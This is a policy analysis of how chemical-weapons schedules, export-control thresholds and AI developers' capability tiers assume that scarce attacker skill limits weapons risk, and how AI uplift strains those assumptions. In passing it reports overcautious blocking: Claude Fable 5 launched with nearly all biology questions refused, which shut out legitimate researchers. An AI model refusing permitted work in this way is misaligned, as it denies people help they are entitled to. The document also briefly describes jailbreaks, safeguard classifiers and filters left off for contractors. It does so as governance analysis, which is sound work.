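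However, the thresholds also keep the number of sites manageable, a purpose unrelated to skill. Industry makes some Schedule 3 chemicals in such large amounts that a threshold of a few kilograms would cover many harmless users. AI also does not make a given quantity more toxic, so the thresholds are as useful for limiting the size of an arsenal as they were in 1997.

The clearest skill discount is in the rules on mixtures. Plants have to declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical only if the chemical's "ease of recovery" and total weight pose a risk under guidelines that the member states approve at their Conference. Recovery depends on both knowledge and equipment. If AI made it much easier, this discount would be one of the easiest to correct, because the Conference could tighten the guidelines without changing the treaty.

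When inspectors first visit a Schedule 2 site, they make a related judgement about its "capability and convertibility" for producing toxic chemicals. They also assess toxicity, stocks and capacity, and the result affects how often they return. An inspector who assumed that conversion would take a team of specialists might now underestimate the risk at some sites. The UK government (2016) states that plants making unlisted organic chemicals are covered because of their versatile production capabilities, so the duty depends on equipment that an inspector can see.

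### The 2019 additions

States have added toxic chemicals to Schedule 1 only once. The additions cover novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The schedules stayed the same from April 1997 until June 2020, although reports about novichoks had appeared in the open literature. Kelle (2022) explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the subject reached the OPCW's agenda only after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. A second incident that June, involving the same chemical, killed someone.

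Under the treaty, any member state may propose a change. The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends the change and nobody objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. Even an uncontested change can therefore take about a year. If anyone objects, the full Conference decides at its next session.

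The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal to change Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). On 14 January 2019 the Council backed an expansion of the list, the first approved change to Schedule 1 since the treaty took effect (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, 2019). The matter still went to the Conference, which adopted the joint proposal and a separate Russian one by consensus on 27 November. No state had to ratify the changes (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and nearly 20 months after the joint proposal.

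Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" amid bitter disputes over compliance, so the next change could easily take longer. States can move faster on minor matters. By October 1999, for example, they had relaxed a notice period for tiny medical samples of one listed toxin.

Kelle's account of the 23 years before the change concerns politics and uncertain science. It does not suggest that states left the agents off because they thought them too hard to make, so the delay is not evidence of a skill discount. The case shows how slowly states can update the schedules. If AI made some unlisted chemical a more realistic threat, states might again wait for an attack before listing it, much as CISA waits for exploitation before it adds a software flaw to the KEV catalog.

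The delay did less damage than it would have under a scheme that relied entirely on its list, because the general purpose criterion already banned the Salisbury agent as a weapon in 2018. Listing added duties to declare the agent and accept inspections, and extended those duties to whole families of related chemicals. This should make new agents less likely to fall outside the list. Kelle still sees limits in using any list to put a general ban into practice, and suggests that member states reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

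### What the OPCW has concluded about AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, has followed AI for more than a decade. The Director-General set up a temporary working group on the Board's recommendation, with a one-year mandate from 1 January 2025. AI remained a priority that year, but the Director-General also asked the Board to keep a broad perspective, according to the report of its 2025 session, OPCW (2025).

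OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group's final report, published in March, finds that both the need for extensive tacit knowledge and limited access to precursors, equipment and supply chains have historically constrained the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. AI planning tools can now lower the technical barriers and save time. The group also expects automated laboratories to reduce reliance on human expertise, though for now most are in advanced research settings. It warns that such changes "may challenge traditional approaches to Convention compliance".

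This amounts to official recognition that scarce skill has been acting as a safeguard. But the group bases its findings on planning and automation mainly on published reviews and expert opinion, with no trial comparing people working with and without AI. Its conclusion about practical skill is a forecast that depends on how quickly automated laboratories spread.

None of the group's 16 recommendations would change the schedules, their criteria or the thresholds. The group wants the OPCW to keep monitoring AI, hire specialists, draw up a list of signs of misuse and encourage companies that sell AI chemistry tools to manage the risks. It also recommends using AI to identify possible chemical threats that the schedules do not yet cover. That could give states an earlier warning than they had in 2018, but only a member state can propose a change to the schedules, not the working group or the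 Board. A public proposal also draws attention to the chemical it names, so there is reason to be cautious about listing everything such a search might find.

The group also proposes an AI system that would make the declarations that verification relies on searchable, while leaving decisions to people. Roughly 90 states submit declarations, which run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, some handwritten, and OPCW staff have to enter the data by hand. With a searchable system, staff could more easily find mismatches, such as one country's declared exports of a chemical differing from another's declared imports. This would improve the chances of spotting a state that diverts chemicals from declared trade.

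### States and small groups

Easier access to expertise probably changes less for a state than for a small group. A government that wants chemical weapons can usually hire chemists, and the treaty, the risk of discovery and the fear of retaliation are more likely to hold it back. AI might still let it run a secret programme with fewer people, which would leave fewer signs. The OPCW's working group similarly warns that reduced dependence on human expertise could alter the traditional indicators of weapons activity.

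A lack of expertise may stop a small group from making a chemical weapon. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had trained chemists and ample money, which most violent groups lack. AI could make up for some of the missing training, but a group would still need materials, equipment and people who could do the dangerous practical work. Without measurements for chemistry, the comparison between small groups and states rests on reasoning about which obstacle matters most to each.

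According to the UK government, the aim of routine inspections is essentially to verify what a plant has declared. They were never meant to find small groups that hide their work and declare nothing. If AI makes such groups more capable, it increases a risk that the inspection system left to national police and to the shortage of skill.

Lower thresholds would not fix this, and they could weaken the checks on industry by reducing the share of sites inspected. For Schedule 3 sites and plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, the treaty limits the combined number of inspections in each state to 3 plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower, per year. A state with 100 such sites can receive 8 inspections. If lower thresholds doubled the number of sites to 200, the limit would rise to 13, or 6.5 for every 100 sites. In a state that went from 400 sites to 800, the limit would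 stay at 20, and the rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 for every 100. The added sites would mostly be legitimate businesses.

The Salisbury case complicates the division between states with large arsenals and groups with small amounts. The attack targeted individuals, and Britain told the OPCW that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied. If Britain was right, a state with plenty of expertise carried out the kind of small attack that tonnage thresholds miss. Kelle asks whether member states are willing to develop new tools to deal with attacks on individuals. Such tools would also help against small groups.

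The controls most likely to affect small groups lie outside the inspection system. The treaty requires each member state to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people in its territory, so police can act against a plot of any size. Precursor export licences and chemical suppliers' checks depend on who is buying and why, so they remain useful when the buyer has good technical advice. Remote laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who send instructions online, could check their customers in the same way because they control the materials and equipment. The OPCW's working group suggests that sellers of advanced AI chemistry tools verify their users' identity and, where appropriate, their purpose. The OPCW can promote such checks but cannot impose them, because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

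## Export-control thresholds and the control of know-how

Governments require a license to export many sensitive goods, and the requirement often applies once a good meets a technical threshold. They agree on most thresholds in informal groups, then write them into national law. The Australia Group covers pathogens and chemicals. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These groups' lists include know-how as well as goods, so easier access to expertise could weaken both the thresholds and the controls on information.

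### How a list entry works

A typical export-control entry names an item, a measurable parameter, a threshold and the duty that applies above it. The best-known threshold is that of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* says the regime urges its 35 members to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Complete systems that meet both figures belong to Category I, and governments apply a strong presumption against exporting them. The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), places other complete systems with a range of at least 300 km in Category II, along with a wide variety of equipment, materials and technologies. Members have more freedom to approve Category II exports.

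The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, brought a rule into force on 19 November 2026 that sets a threshold for the capacity of equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

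| Item | Parameter | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets and drones, MTCR Category I | Payload and range | 500 kg over 300 km | Licence, with a strong presumption of refusal |
| Other complete rockets and drones, MTCR Category II | Range | 300 km | Licence, decided case by case |
| Advanced chips for data centres serving certain foreign companies | Total processing performance | 12,000,000 | US licence |
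| Unpublished AI model weights, under a US rule of January 2025 | Operations used in training | 10²⁶ | US licence, though BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this |

### What the thresholds assume about skill

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the lists rarely give reasons for their numbers. The MTCR's 500 kg payload threshold is usually explained as the approximate weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, so it rests on an assumption about the designers' skill. The regime partly makes up for this by also urging members to restrict missiles meant to deliver any weapon of mass destruction.

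In other respects the missile threshold depends little on the buyer's skill, because it measures what a finished system can do. Because range can be traded against payload, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires officials to consider what a rocket could carry over 300 km, regardless of the load the seller advertises.

Skill matters more for parts and machine tools. A buyer still has to turn them into a working weapon, and few buyers could, which is partly why governments can be more flexible about them. If AI made this kind of engineering easier, the same parts would pose a greater risk. Governments also have reason to be flexible because, as the handbook notes, most Category II equipment has other uses, and that will remain true however skilled buyers become.

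A capacity threshold should be lower if AI helps people get more out of the same equipment. Suppose regulators consider 100 units of some output dangerous and expect a competent team to get 2 units from each unit of capacity. They would set the threshold at 50. If AI advice let the same team get 4 units, the threshold ought to be 25. Similarly, if AI helped engineers get twice as much useful work out of each chip, a data centre at the 12,000,000 limit could do what once took 24,000,000. The gain is smaller for equipment that already runs near its physical limit.

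Equipment below a threshold can still need a licence. Most export-control systems have catch-all rules, which require exporters to apply for one if they know, or the government has told them, that an unlisted item is meant for a weapon of mass destruction. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, these rules depend on the buyer's purpose, so they don't count a lack of skill as a safeguard. The people applying them still might. For example, a sales manager who sees that a customer has no trained staff may conclude that the customer couldn't build a weapon anyway. AI makes that conclusion less safe than it used to be.

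### Know-how as something to license

The Wassenaar lists define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulas and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. For most entries, the controls cover only the information "required" to reach the listed performance. That information stays controlled even if someone could also use it to make an unlisted product.

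This definition covers tacit knowledge. An engineer who spends a month in a foreign factory may pass on more than a crate of manuals would, and the rules treat the visit as a transfer that needs a licence. The rules work well as long as an official can identify in advance who is sending the know-how, who is receiving it and what it concerns.

Two exclusions keep ordinary science outside the controls. The first covers information in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on passing it on. The second covers basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim. The missile regime's annex also defines both terms.

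US law goes further than most in controlling the transfer of know-how between individuals. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign nationals under the rule, so it does not restrict what they tell each other.

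### Guidance that a model assembles from public material

The exclusion for public information makes practical sense, since a licence cannot withdraw a paper that anybody can already read. Public information also seemed fairly safe to leave uncontrolled because readers needed expertise to find the right papers, reconcile them and work out the missing details. The results of the screen-based biology study suggest that a language model can do some of that work.

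The rules fit an AI model's answers much less neatly than they fit a training visit.

| Situation | Do the controls on technology apply? |
|---|---|
| An engineer teaches a foreign customer to build listed equipment | Yes, as technical assistance |
| A company sends unpublished production instructions abroad | Yes, as technical data |
| A researcher publishes basic research | No |
| An online model repeats published material to a foreign user | Probably not |
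| An online model combines published material into new guidance for a foreign user | Unsettled |
| An online model gives the same guidance to a citizen in its own country | No, because nobody has exported anything |

The most important case, a model trained entirely on public data, is unsettled. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a model can combine the data in new ways that "may constitute new controlled information". If they are right, the combination may need a licence even though each source is free to share, and the company that runs the model may be responsible for the export. The Wassenaar definition of technical assistance doesn't require the assistant to be human, so a model that answers a customer's questions might count as a consultant.

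Even if this reading is correct, licensing would be a poor way to enforce it. A US licence can take a month or more, while a model answers in seconds, and nobody can describe the answer to an official before the user has asked the question. In practice the developer would have to train the model to refuse or install a filter that blocks such answers. The threat of liability could give developers a reason to do this well, which Bloomfield and colleagues count as a benefit of the current rules.

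The controls should remain more effective for hands-on training. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that a visiting experienced practitioner still teaches something a model does not. A government with limited staff might therefore achieve more by checking visits and training contracts than by checking documents.

### When the controls slow down safety tests

Evaluators can only find out whether a model gives dangerous biological guidance by asking for it and recording the answers. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals, so showing them the results may count as an export even if everyone works in the same US office. Developers want to finish these evaluations within weeks, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they have to wait for a licence, run a worse test with only US citizens, or risk breaking the law.

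How difficult it is for a company to involve foreign experts in its tests depends on which regulations apply. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods let exporters share certain biological technologies with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence, which covers many allied experts. The State Department's rules for military technology have no such exemption for biological agents, even for Britain, Canada and Australia. Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years, so a company would not have to apply before every test.

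Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that rules against bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them. Their argument is legal, and they do not describe any evaluation that a licence delayed or ruined. But OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were a "regulatory roadblock" to safety testing, so at least one large developer considers the problem real. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow remedy of official guidance, faster reviews and an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records.

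### Controlling the model itself

A government that cannot license every answer a model gives might license the model instead. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists among the rule's additions a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it. Entry 4E091 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take nine or ten months to perform that many.

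Training compute is an attractive basis for a threshold because it can be measured and does not depend on who uses the model or how skilled they are, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after two years they could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a quarter as many. The entry would control the older model but not the equally capable newer one.

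The rule also left out models whose weights the developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this put most open-source development outside the controls. The exclusion follows the same logic as the one for public information, and a licence could probably have achieved little after publication. The rule also did not cover people who use a closed model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It could therefore hinder a foreign government or company that wanted its own copy of a leading model, but it did almost nothing about a novice who only wanted answers.

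The rule's one provision on remote use was aimed at training. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes a presumption that certain cloud services for Chinese AI development would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. This would have made cloud providers responsible for what customers built on their computers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule remained law, so companies still had to comply. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the original rule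 was still in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, until November 2026, so the threshold for AI models stayed in US regulations for eighteen months without being enforced.

### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an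 AI model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters usually name specific customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment, and that an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but did not specify what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

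The order had no technical threshold. It followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

The two sides were in effect arguing about uplift. If anybody could get the same help from another model, the ratio U for that task was close to 1, and removing Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the letter contained no technical findings to weigh against its account. The government could have settled much of the argument by publishing a comparison of Fable with the alternatives.

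Nationality was also a crude criterion for the ban, because it is a poor indicator of whether someone intends to attack a computer system. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, after evaluating "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Under the terms reported by the broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the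 government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to do so.

Those terms concern the developer's conduct, which is easier to check than the intentions of hundreds of millions of users. But they came from a private negotiation under threat of a shutdown. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, calls the outcome an emerging system of "de facto licensing". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for such models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

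### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful because export law mostly concerns transfers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce's best counter-argument is that access can eventually reveal the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. The comparison is reasonable, though it may understate how much a well-funded laboratory can learn from millions of answers.

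BIS's past opinions also count against the order. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the agency decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use remotely but not download. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access.

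Rozenshtein still considers the order's authority plausible, because answers that contain information needed to develop or use a listed item might count as controlled technology. That theory fits the danger better than the others, since it concerns what the user learns. It would support controlling certain kinds of answer, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also need to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

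### Physical thresholds when skill is cheap

The November 2026 rule put the emphasis back on equipment. BIS (2026) presents it as aligning the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. The licence requirement applies to the export of chips, which have a seller, a buyer and a location. BIS kept part of its older position on remote access.

There is a good argument for this emphasis. If a weapon takes both skill and equipment, and skill becomes easy to get, lack of equipment still holds most people back. Suppose 1,000 groups want a weapon, 10% have the skill and 20% could buy the equipment if nobody controlled it. If skill and equipment are independent, 20 groups would have both. A control that stops three-quarters of them would stop 15 and miss 5. If AI raises the share with enough skill to 50%, 100 groups would have both, and the same control would stop 75 and miss 25.

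The control now stops five times as many groups, but five times as many also get past it. It would stop a smaller share if better advice let some groups manage with equipment below the threshold. If that share fell to half, the control would stop 50 groups and miss 50. This is a reason to keep physical thresholds and enforce them well, but it doesn't show that the old thresholds are still low enough.

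Experience with missiles offers some support for controlling parts. The Missile Technology Control Regime is credited with slowing or stopping missile programmes, according to the Arms Control Association. But those programmes also lacked experienced engineers, so their record does not show how well controls on parts would work alone. For AI models, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are a plausible chokepoint because few companies can make them.

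Lower thresholds would catch more of the groups that the current ones miss, but they would also burden ordinary trade. Suppose a lower number raised licence applications from 2,000 a year to 20,000, and each took an official three hours. The agency would need about 30 more full-time staff, mostly to approve harmless sales, and it might look less carefully at the dangerous ones. Exporters would also have to wait, and some customers would buy elsewhere. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers will find it harder to commit to American AI if they think Washington can switch it off. The source is an interested party and made this prediction four days after the June order.

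Regulators can limit this burden by combining a threshold with facts about the customer. In the November rule, the 12,000,000 limit applies only to computing power for companies from certain countries. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so the limit applies to a customer's total computing power. Even so, BIS judged the risk of diversion serious enough to add licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Many ordinary businesses in those five countries will now need a licence because other buyers might divert chips.

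## Tiers for AI models defined by whom they help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that puts a model in a higher tier once it gives certain people enough help with an attack. The higher tier requires safeguards such as filtering answers and protecting the model from theft. Unlike the schemes for pathogens or software flaws, these policies require developers to test how far a model makes up for an attacker's missing skill. Export rules for AI have instead relied on counts of chips or training operations, which do not measure whether a model makes a weapon easier to build.

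These tiers still count attacker skill as a safeguard, because a model that helps only skilled people can stay in a lower tier than one that helps beginners.

### The people each threshold names

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, which the company restated in May 2026 as Tiers 2 and 3 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document explains how OpenAI meets new laws in California and the EU. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from its laboratory, Google DeepMind.

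| Threshold | Person or group named | What the model must help with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Making or obtaining, and using, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
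| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" actors | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | "An expert", or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing all the laboratory work |
| Google, weapons of mass destruction | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Causing additional harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Nobody in 2025, "small organizations" in 2026 | Removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks |
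| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody | Attacking many well-defended systems without human help |
| Google, cyber | Nobody | High-impact attacks that add harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so its threshold is not about the general public, and neither is Anthropic's. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial may have been less skilled than the people these thresholds describe, so a model that failed to help them could still help a biology graduate.

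Google's wording refers to resources, which can include money and staff as well as skill. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for the same actors. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the two tiers are very similar except that the new one covers "significant" harm and the older one "severe" harm. Google therefore separates the tiers by the severity of harm, not by skill.

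OpenAI says it does not set a threshold for nuclear weapons because much of the expertise is classified, which makes the risk hard to study, and because an attacker would need fissile material and special equipment. Scarce expertise is therefore only part of its reason.

### From baseline to safeguards

A developer first needs a baseline for what the person could do without the model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google assumes a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes access to "the best AI models as of 2023". These fixed dates are hard to test against because a trial's control group uses today's internet, which contains material that AI has since helped produce.

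The developer then tests the model, people using it, or both. OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower studies, including laboratory work. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold before the next full assessment.

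Each company then decides for itself whether the gain is large enough for its own product to need costly safeguards. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's requires a model to help "significantly", but neither company quantifies its term. OpenAI's leaders decide after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the risk assessment.

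At OpenAI's High level, safeguards must be in place before outsiders can use the model. At the Critical level, they must also be in place during development, because a thief or the model itself could do damage before release.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required level 3, or ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. In a small planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

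That result did not show that a novice could carry out the plan. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards because, since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

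The protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unfiltered answers, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. This reasoning fits a threshold about novices, though the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the activation.

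Active Site's trial, which included Opus 4, was too small to show whether the precaution was needed, and this was still unknown more than a year after the decision. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of Anthropic's June 2026 release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to make such weapons. A precautionary tier can therefore stay in force indefinitely without anyone finding out whether the model belongs in it.

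A precaution also has drawbacks if the danger turns out to be small. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which also shut out legitimate researchers.

A tier also doesn't guarantee that its safeguards are working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for chemical and biological weapons had been off for some contractors for eleven months. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody at the company noticed it for most of a year, though the danger was probably limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

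### Later decisions

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High in biology | Precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | "A much less clear judgment" on CB-2 than for earlier models |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Stricter controls for possible Critical cyber capability | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold |

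In June 2025, before its first such decision, OpenAI expected successors to its o3 model to reach the High level and gave "novice uplift" as the concern (Fortune, 2025).

Astra is the only one of these models for which a developer moved from doubt to a firm conclusion, a process that took 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the early signs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests were conclusive. Cyber tests produce results quickly and need no human participants, which may be why the company could resolve this doubt while doubts about biological capabilities remain.

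The case also shows how much discretion a developer has in applying its own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls. It released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

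Anthropic also changed a threshold at a sensitive moment, revising its definition for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5 and judged the model to be below that threshold. The company said it wanted to follow the threat more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. Developers do learn more about a danger as their models approach it, and a policy they can revise in weeks avoids the long delays of the chemical schedules. But a tier does not tightly constrain a company that can redefine it just before it applies.

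### When the person helped is already skilled

The case for a novice threshold is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose 990 novices and 10 experts want to carry out an attack. Without AI, 0.1% of the novices and 10% of the experts would succeed, about one person from each group. A model that made novices ten times as likely to succeed would add about nine attacks. A model that tripled the experts' success rate would add two. If all attacks did equal harm, a developer would be right to worry more about the model that helps novices. If an expert's attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, the model that helps experts would be more than twice as dangerous, but a novice threshold would miss that model.

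Under OpenAI's 2026 tiers, a model that offers experts only minor help in biology belongs in the lowest tier, and one that helps them counts as Critical only if it enables a highly dangerous new threat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* lists "expert enhancement" alongside novice uplift as a danger that OpenAI itself identified for ChatGPT Agent.

Mythos 5 fell between the thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not meet the threshold for novel weapons. A model could halve the time a specialist needs without being able to replace the specialist. According to Anthropic (2026), its March 2025 policy included a level for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". That level might have covered more of the gap. In practice, the company does not rely on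 the threshold alone, since its broad block on biology questions also affected skilled users.

Cyber thresholds have a related weakness. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. OpenAI's 2026 mention of small organisations partly answers this, but its examples are still mostly about automation. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though cyber drove more of the changes in the company's latest risk assessment than any other subject, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so its most prominent access decision did not depend on a tier.

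### Marginal or absolute risk

A developer can compare a new model with the best available alternative, which gives its marginal risk, or with a fixed point in the past, which gives an absolute measure of what people can now do. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing a harmful task, and each new model makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before. After ten models the chance is 6.2%. If a tier starts when the uplift ratio U reaches 2, the fourth model reaches it when compared with the original 1%, but no model ever reaches it when compared with the one before.

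All three developers avoid this problem in at least some thresholds by using fixed baselines, but each also lets rivals' models affect what happens after a model reaches a threshold.

| Developer | How rivals' models can matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may justify going ahead partly because other models pose similar risks. If the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis, and if the argument plays a major role, its board and an oversight trust must approve. |
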